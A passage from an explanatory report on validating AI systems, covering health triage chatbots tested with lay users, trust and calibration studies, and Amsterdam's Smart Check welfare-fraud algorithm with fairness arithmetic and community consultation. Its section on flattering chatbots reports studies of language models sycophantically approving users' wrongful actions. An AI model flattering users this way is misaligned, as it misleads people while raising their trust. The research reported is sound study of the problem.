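The findings may also not generalise far because participants were reading about symptoms rather than feeling them, the scenarios covered common conditions, and newer systems have since overtaken all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

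Some tests of newer systems involve no human users, so they do not show what patients would do with the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, under varying conditions, and it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports tests of several newer models, including GPT-5.2, and finds that the measured failure rate depends partly on the format of the test.

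### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found that information was lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% when conversing with participants. Participants then included one in their final answer in fewer than 35% of cases, so they often left out a correct suggestion the model had made.

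The first loss happened partly because people left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The second loss is understandable because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

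Two conversations with GPT-4o show how much can depend on a single detail. Both users were given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised the first user to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, an important warning sign. A doctor would have asked the first user about it.

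*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs skip the stage in which a patient's vague complaint becomes a case that someone can diagnose. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases. A test that starts with a complete, well-ordered history therefore leaves out much of the doctor's work.

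### Benchmarks and simulated patients

Developers rarely test with real patients because it is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have predicted their results.

The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. MedQA may measure medical knowledge well enough, but it lacks construct validity as a measure of how much a model helps patients.

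The second method was to replace the participants with simulated ones. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use simple language and no medical knowledge, and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 61% of conversations and choosing the right course of action in 57%. Their choices also varied much less than real people's. For 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. The simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios would make real people struggle to choose the right action, and it did not predict at all which conditions they would miss.

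A more realistic simulator might do better, since this one used a short set of instructions and a model from 2024. But a simulated patient has read the whole scenario and tends to report it in an orderly way, unlike many real patients.

Simulated users remain common in experiments. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) presents a framework for evaluating emergency triage tools for patients. In it, GPT-5.2 powers one of the triage tools, simulates the patients who consult it and grades the results, though people also rated the output on 40 cases. When one model fills all three roles, the simulated patient is likely to phrase things in a way that the tool interprets correctly and the grader scores highly. Simulated patients are a cheap way to find obvious faults before a trial, but a poor way to estimate how often real patients will come to harm.

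### Judging an answer by how it sounds

When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their decisions, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who can't check the content of an answer have to judge it by what they can see, such as its tone and length.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. This probability can serve as a measure of the model's confidence, but users don't normally see it. In the experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now outdated, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

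The researchers measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people are 90% confident in a batch of answers and 60% of the answers are right, their confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured it by how often people had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. People who were guessing would do so half the time.

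The models' probabilities favoured the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their wording did not convey.

People were also less well calibrated than the models, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly overconfident. This result needs more caution because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who reasonably expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions affects the discrimination result less, because that result does not depend on the overall share of right answers.

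Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore raise confidence in the triage app by making its answers longer, without changing the advice.

People also use a system's performance on familiar tasks to judge how well it handles unfamiliar ones. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people classified familiar and unfamiliar shapes or animals with help from a simulated AI. When the AI began making mistakes on familiar items, such as calling an octopus a snake, people also followed it less on unfamiliar ones. Generalising this way is sensible if the system is about equally good at both. But a patient who gets good advice on colds from a triage app may wrongly assume it is just as good on chest pain.

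When the AI's accuracy recovered after the run of mistakes, some participants saw a message, such as an apology, a denial or a notice that developers had updated the model. Those who saw the update notice ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. Longer answers also raised trust without any improvement in the system.

### Flattering chatbots

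Language models tend to agree with users and praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common this is. Across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

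The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined having written such a post and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds.

People who received approval became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, they were 25% more convinced that they were right than people who received criticism, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% better. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

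In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI lower than the supposed person, but its approval influenced them just as much.

These experiments are the clearest case of perceived trustworthiness rising while actual trustworthiness falls. People often ask for advice because they want a view other than their own, and an adviser who always agrees with them cannot provide one. If people trust that adviser more, their trust is misleading evidence of the advice's quality. A developer that adjusts its model to please users could raise the model's ratings while making its advice worse. Cheng and colleagues suspect this has already happened, though their experiments did not test how ratings affect training.

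The experiments support this argument less firmly than the headline figures suggest. They had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral answers as approval. According to the 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of the gap in trust may therefore be due to people disliking a chatbot that condemns them.

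The live conversations are also weak evidence about trustworthiness because nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts. The critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove of whatever the user said, so it was not necessarily a better adviser than the flattering one. The experiments with forum posts are more convincing because a community had judged who was at fault, though its verdicts reflect mainly American norms. The differences in trust were also modest, and participants reported only what they intended to do, after a single session. How people behave after months of flattery may be different.

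A patient with chest pain who hopes it is only indigestion may phrase his question to invite agreement. In the ChatGPT Health test, some cases mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in borderline cases these comments raised the odds of a changed recommendation almost twelvefold, mostly towards less urgent care. The uncertainty was wide, from about 4 to 37 times. The result suggests that a patient's own wishful thinking could affect the advice he gets, though it does not prove that the tool's answers were shaped to please the user.

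### Explanations, uncertainty and warnings

In most experiments, explanations did little to help professionals, and they may do harm when people lack the knowledge to question them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position. Participants read each CV and saw a suitability score from an AI. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how qualities such as work experience and English skills had affected the score.

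Participants noticed many of the inaccurate scores. Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by about 15 points out of 100 and from the inaccurate ones by about 27. The researchers attribute this to violated expectations, meaning that participants formed an impression from the CV and, when the score didn't match it, trusted the system less and followed it less closely.

People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores, even though the charts should have made the errors easier to spot by showing applicants losing points for qualities that the CV listed as strengths. They also reported understanding the system better. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation can be convincing. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. About 40% of the participants had experience of selecting applicants, and the main results held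 after the researchers accounted for this.

Being surprised by a system's output can protect people only if their expectations are sound. These participants could compare the score with the CV. A patient who thinks he has indigestion will be surprised by a correct warning about his heart and reassured by a wrong answer that matches his guess.

Stating uncertainty is more promising. Steyvers and colleagues gave people answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected responses in which the wording happened to match rather than building a system to match it, so a working product might perform differently.

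Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help participants give better answers themselves, because most knew too little about the subject. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. An expression of uncertainty is useful to patients only if they can get help elsewhere, so it is better to include a number they can ring immediately.

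The simplest remedy is to tell people to be sceptical. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested such an instruction at Paderborn University in Germany. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then with advice from a mock AI. Some sorted geometric shapes, while others distinguished real photographs from AI-generated images. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, got steadily worse until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered. The researchers told both groups that the AI was very good but made occasional errors, and told one group to also stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

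The researchers scored performance with a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

For the photographs, the hit rate could be the share of fake images that a person calls fake, and the false alarm rate could be the share of real images they call fake. The function *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2, and someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0.

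The AI's advice raised the average *d′* by 0.89 in the first group and by 0.85 in the group told to be sceptical. The sceptical group gained less from correct advice, and there was no clear sign that incorrect advice harmed them less. The overall difference is tiny, and the result varied across the study's four sub-experiments, with the sceptical group doing better in one. The instruction therefore seems not to have helped.

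General scepticism can backfire. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a warning leads people to reject ten more answers in every hundred, without helping them pick out the bad ones. On average, they will reject nine right answers for each wrong one. Scepticism helps only if people can direct it at the wrong answers, or if one kind of error is much worse than the other. In triage, missing an emergency is much worse than calling an ambulance needlessly. A rule such as "call an ambulance for crushing chest pain, whatever the app says" could therefore be worthwhile even if it caused many needless calls, and patients could follow it without having to judge the app.

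*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using language models. The cards lowered trust in the models for health information by about 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specifically about health lowered it further. But overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence, while those who knew less mainly lost trust.

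The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, so it can't show whether the lower trust was better calibrated. Participants also had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which probably made them pay more attention than they would to a warning in an ordinary app. Even under those conditions, the warnings lowered trust more than they helped people decide what to trust.

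### What to validate for lay users

The health authority should test the triage app with people who resemble its future users and compare them with a group who use what they would otherwise have used, such as an online search or an advice line. Without that comparison, the authority might release an app that gives accurate advice but leaves patients no better off. The main measure should be whether people choose the right care, with missed emergencies counted separately from needless hospital visits.

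A trial should also record the step at which each failure occurs. The patient must report the important facts, the app must give the right advice, and the patient must then understand the advice and act on it. If each of these four steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about two patients in three get the right care. Improving the app's medical knowledge helps only with the second step. If patients keep leaving out facts, the developer should make the app ask for them, as a doctor would.

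Researchers can test comprehension by asking people to explain in their own words what the app told them to do, how soon to do it, and what change should make them seek help earlier. Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute. In the recruitment study, participants who saw explanations felt they understood the system better, but they followed its errors more closely.

Researchers should test separately whether lay users recognize errors. They can give volunteers written cases in which some of the advice is wrong, as in the trials with physicians, and should tell the volunteers afterwards which answers were wrong. If people can't spot the dangerous errors, a disclaimer won't make the app safe, and the developer will have to prevent those errors or pass such cases to a nurse.

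Average results can hide harm to people who are ill, frightened, very old or unused to technology. Bean and colleagues balanced their groups to resemble the UK population, but everybody in the study spoke English and was comfortable enough online to join a research panel. The authority would need to recruit the people such panels miss directly, for instance through clinics and interpreters. In the experiments on flattery, the effects held across differences in age, personality and familiarity with AI, so the authority also shouldn't assume that only vulnerable people need protection.

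Satisfaction is worth measuring because people won't use an app they dislike. But the authority should report it separately from the quality of the advice and never let a high score for one make up for a low score for the other. At the end of the symptom study, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes, even though they had been no better at choosing the right care and worse at working out what might be wrong.

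## Cases from communities affected by automated decisions

People scored by a public agency cannot opt out, whereas a patient who distrusts a triage app can call a doctor instead. The agency chooses the system, runs it and acts on the results, often without telling the people it scores. Rotterdam, for example, used an algorithm to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that people did not know whether or why the algorithm had flagged them, although a flag could lead to an investigation and the loss of benefits.

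Affected communities may also reject the system's purpose. Nurses and the makers of triage software both want patients to get the right care, so both welcome greater accuracy. A welfare applicant may object to being treated as a suspect, however accurate the system is. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes this point about COMPAS, an American program that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Even without that disparity, a court that jailed people before trial because of their scores would be locking them up for crimes they had not committed.

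People can dispute what the score measures, too. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in American child protection, describes a tool that gives each child reported to the authorities a score from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The predicted chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, so even at the top score slightly more than half the children would stay at home. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with the agency. A parent could fairly ask how much of the score reflects danger to her child rather than the agency's past interest in her family.

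### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications its investigators should examine, in 2019. Few such systems are so well documented. MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describe it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city gave them several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The reporters therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

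Amsterdam had good reason to be careful after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city's own investigations also burdened applicants. Investigators could demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they examined. Amsterdam hoped Smart Check would send investigators fewer applications, with a higher share of real errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

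The project followed most of the advice in the standards and guidelines:

- The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects a score.
- The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.
- The city tested the model for bias and, unusually, tested its own caseworkers for comparison.
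- It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte.
- It published an entry in the national register of government algorithms.

That entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, also describes the human checks. One employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision. Staff would be trained not to rely too heavily on the model.

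### The council that said no

In late 2021 the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. Two more meetings did not persuade the council. In March 2022, before the first bias results were available, it advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights.

The council had several reasons, according to the city's own account on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam. It considered the use of age and some other variables discriminatory, and it objected to algorithms that processed citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities.

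When fraud is rare, it is hard for even a good tool to avoid flagging mostly innocent people. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. Suppose a tool caught 70% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest applicants. Of every 1,000 applicants, it would flag 21 who had committed fraud and about 49 who had not. Smart Check looked for errors more broadly, so its own figures would differ.

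The team removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, then continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council had also made a specific argument about proportionality, which removing variables did not address.

### Bias removed, then reversed

Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal "false positive share", meaning that the same percentage of each group's applicants should face a wrongful investigation. The first model failed this test in May 2022. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as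 people with a Western one. The caseworkers were instead biased towards wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

The developers reweighted the records of about 3,400 past investigations that they had used to train the model. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among applications that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. The model then wrongly flagged similar shares of both groups, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and people without children, which nobody had tried to correct, widened.

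In the 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The journalists found that it led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications that warranted one. Its bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones.

The training data partly explains the failure. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such records will probably flag too many people unless somebody raises its threshold. This mismatch does not explain why the bias changed direction. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) argues more generally that developers should recheck an apparently fair model against the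 population it is used on, because the proportion of positive cases in each group may differ from that in the test data.

The city described the results more favourably, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance deserves more weight because they published data and code, while the city's summary contains no figures. The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone could quite easily produce that 22% gap.

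In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the safeguards work?

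One reading is that the bias tests worked. The city tested Smart Check on a limited number of people, looked for harm, found signs of it and stopped. Without the tests, the model might have run for years, as other Dutch systems had. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that a simple rule-based system at the national student finance agency contributed to indirect discrimination between 2012 and 2023.

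People who hold this view can also point out that stopping the pilot did not make welfare checks fair. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city had already written to councillors who wanted to know how it prevented bias when handling benefit applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

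Others argued that good practice could not make the system acceptable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" on a fundamentally bad idea. He warned that reweighting by nationality could disadvantage migrant women, and that correcting this could disadvantage migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questioned whether a city may judge people by data on how others had behaved. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, but thought the city should instead have dealt with the cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of claimants.

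The pilot showed that the safeguards could detect a failing model, which supports the defenders. But it could not refute de Zwart or the council, because their main objection would also have applied to an accurate, unbiased model. If the results had been good, the city would probably have continued against the advice of the people it was scoring. An elected politician still had to decide to stop the project, and he did so partly because he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

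### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness before testing for it, and the choice affected the result. Lighthouse Reports compared several definitions for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
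| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears to have disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the measures in the top three rows. On the measure in the bottom row, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

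These conflicts come from arithmetic as well as from bad design. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out an equation that holds for any group and any tool that flags people:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a welfare check, the symbols mean:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group whose applications really contain a serious error.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right.
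- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of applications with errors that the tool misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of correct applications that it flags.

The equation follows from counting right and wrong flags. The tool rightly flags a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one, so multiplying by that ratio gives the fraction of the group it wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the fraction with correct applications, gives the FPR.

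Two hypothetical groups of 3,000 applicants each differ only in their base rates of errors. In both, 60% of flags are right (PPV = 0.6) and the tool misses 30% of the applications with errors (FNR = 0.3).

| | Group A (*p* = 0.3) | Group B (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 900 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 630 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 420 | 140 |
| Correct applications | 2,100 | 2,700 |
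| False-positive rate | 420/2,100 = 20% | 140/2,700 = about 5% |

Among applicants who have done nothing wrong, those in Group A are almost four times as likely to be investigated as those in Group B. Yet flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of errors in each.

The developer can equalise the false-positive rates only by making the tool worse in another way. If it brings Group A's rate down to Group B's and keeps PPV at 0.6, the tool will catch 18% of the errors in Group A instead of 70%. If it raises Group B's rate to 20% and keeps catching 70% of the errors, the tool will wrongly flag 540 people in Group B instead of 140, and only 28% of the flags in that group will be right. Amsterdam's measure, the share of all applicants who are wrongly flagged, would not avoid the conflict either. If that share were 14% in each group, the false-positive rate would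 still be 20% in Group A and about 16% in Group B.

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is the best-known real case. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed and the program's high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, its error rates had to differ between them. The difference can still be harmful, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

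Which kind of equality between groups matters most depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for decisions to detain people. For a score that a doctor compares with a single threshold, it prioritizes calibration, meaning that a given score indicates the same risk in every group. The health authority uses its ranked list to offer a benefit (a call or a home visit), so false negatives are the most serious error for residents.

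*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) observes that base rates depend partly on how people respond to rewards and penalties, so a government could in theory avoid the conflict by adjusting these until the base rates match. But if following the rules is generally a greater burden for one group, the government would have to set different rewards and penalties for each group, which many people would also call unfair. Adding more fairness criteria doesn't help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results to every finite checklist of criteria. It also shows that removing sensitive data has limits, because when base rates differ, data with no trace of group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome.

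The base rates may also be wrong, because an agency knows only about the errors it has found, and it finds more of them in groups it investigates more often or judges more harshly. Correcting the data can create a false sense of success. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which adjusted hiring data looked fair on the usual measures, while data from field tests of employers still showed a gap of about 10%.

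A developer can calculate the harm each option would cause, but has no special authority to decide who should bear it. Public opinion can inform that decision. Narayanan describes a study that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, according to the study, no existing risk tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Narayanan argues that such choices belong to democratic politics, and that statistical measures of fairness are at best a warning that something may be wrong with the wider system.

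### What affected people ask for

Much of the research with affected people concerns child welfare in the United States, where agencies use predictive scores to help decide which families to investigate. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uneasy about algorithms largely because they already distrusted the child welfare system. Brown and colleagues recommended greater transparency and better communication.

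*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents affected by the child welfare system. The researchers explained how the predictive tools work, asked about their advantages and drawbacks, and invited each participant to propose at least four changes to the tools or the system. Most participants opposed the current tools and thought they would make existing problems worse.

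The results may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a tool and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton and colleagues worked independently and asked whether agencies should use such tools at all. About a third of the participants in the Stapleton study also came through an organisation for affected parents, whose members may be more critical than most. Neither study can show what share of affected families opposes the tools, but an agency that asks only how to improve its algorithm is unlikely to find out how many people would prefer that it not use one.

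Participants in the 2022 workshops proposed solutions with little or no technology. They also suggested using data to evaluate the agency and its staff, to direct help to families before any harm occurred, and to advise teachers and others legally required to report suspected abuse on when not to make a report. De Zwart had a similar idea for Amsterdam, an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

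*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews work on technology in child welfare, which has consistently found that the algorithms focus on families' failings and neglect their strengths. Researchers increasingly want tools that help caseworkers support families rather than tools that predict which families will fail. In a Dutch doctoral thesis, Kersing (2026) quotes a woman named Ceylan who wants people on welfare to see every file, note and notification that the municipality holds about them, and says nothing should "happen without our knowledge".

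Such studies leave out some of the people with the most at stake. Stapleton and colleagues held workshops mainly with parents and workers, excluded anyone under 18, and recruited few people who had grown up in foster care. A parent under investigation and a child in danger may want different things from the same tool.

### Consultation and the power to refuse

Agencies can involve affected people in several ways, which differ in how much power the agency gives up. In an impact assessment, the agency records whom a system could harm and how it will reduce the risk, but its own staff usually write the assessment. In co-design workshops, affected people help shape the system. A citizens' jury is a small group, often chosen by lot, that hears evidence on both sides and makes a recommendation. A right to refuse lets a person opt out of the system, or lets a community block it.

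A jury that represents the public well may still represent the affected community badly. If 4% of a city's residents receive welfare, a randomly chosen jury of 20 has a 44% chance of including no recipients. The organisers of a jury on a welfare algorithm would have to reserve seats for recipients or convene a separate panel.

Critics charge that consultation is often for show. Stapleton and colleagues note that many projects invite affected people to comment on technical details but give them no say in the system's purpose or whether to build it. Narayanan accuses companies of adopting the language of fairness because technical adjustments threatened them less than deeper reform. Even elected representatives can be involved too late. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam city councillor, learned of Smart Check after years of development, in the month its pilot was due to start. She felt that the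 city was informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

Smart Check supports the critics only in part. Participation had a much clearer influence on the system's design than on whether the city went ahead with it. In response to the Participation Council's advice, the developers used fewer variables and dropped age. Openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the development phase, and that the politicians who later ended the project shared the council's concerns. But the decision to stop came about 20 months after the council's advice, and in that time the city ran the model on real applicants.

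The city abolished the council in January 2024, explaining that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. The council's successor is still advisory but has a stronger guarantee of representation. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), clients or their organisations hold at least six of up to twelve seats.

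People outside official consultations have sometimes achieved more. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers who were not on a design team organised against an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

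### What to validate for affected communities

Before the health authority ranks residents for home visits, it should ask them whether they accept the purpose. It has to ask before it has spent most of the budget, and it has to be prepared to accept "no" as an answer. It should also tell residents about the alternatives. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether Amsterdam could have spent the money on staff to contact people in person, and residents might likewise prefer more visiting nurses to a better ranking. People will disagree, so the authority should say beforehand how it will weigh a strong objection from the group most affected against support from everyone else.

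The authority should then establish who bears the errors. Residents and their representatives can help choose which error rates to compare if somebody shows them the consequences as numbers of people, as in the table for Groups A and B. The authority should measure the existing process in the same way, because a biased algorithm may replace equally biased staff. It also needs to repeat the test on the residents it actually ranks, and to look at combinations such as older women in one district where these groups are large enough. Equal error rates are not enough, because a list in random order would also treat every group alike but would not help anyone find the residents who need a visit.

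A public register gives only general notice. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) counts more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 Dutch public organisations, which is useful to journalists and researchers. But a resident would not look for a ranking there unless she already knew that one might exist. The authority should write to each resident, explain what data it uses and what the score affects, and test the letter on people of different ages and languages. Residents with low scores need the letter most, because they have no other way to learn that they have missed out on a visit.

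An appeal must lead to a person who can change the result. Narayanan thinks agencies and companies neglect appeals and explanations because these require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason for automating. He describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors are found, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. The authority should therefore count the cost of appeals when it calculates whether the ranking saves money.

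The authority can test the appeals process much as it would test the model. Suppose 60% of people with a wrong score understand the letter, 30% of those appeal, and 70% of the appeals succeed. The process then corrects only about 126 of every 1,000 errors. A low number of appeals may mean that the letter is unclear or that people are afraid to complain, so the authority should check a random sample of scores that nobody has challenged. When a resident wins an appeal, the authority should correct her score and provide her visit promptly, and the developer should correct any training data that contains the mistake.

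Finally, the authority must decide who may stop the project, and on what evidence. The developers should not decide alone, since people who have worked on a system for years tend to want one more round of improvements, as Amsterdam's team did. Before the pilot begins, the authority could name an official outside the team who must suspend the ranking if an agreed limit is exceeded or if the results are too uncertain to show that the ranking is safe. It could also let the residents' representatives suspend it until elected politicians hold a public vote.

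## Audits and records of systems in use

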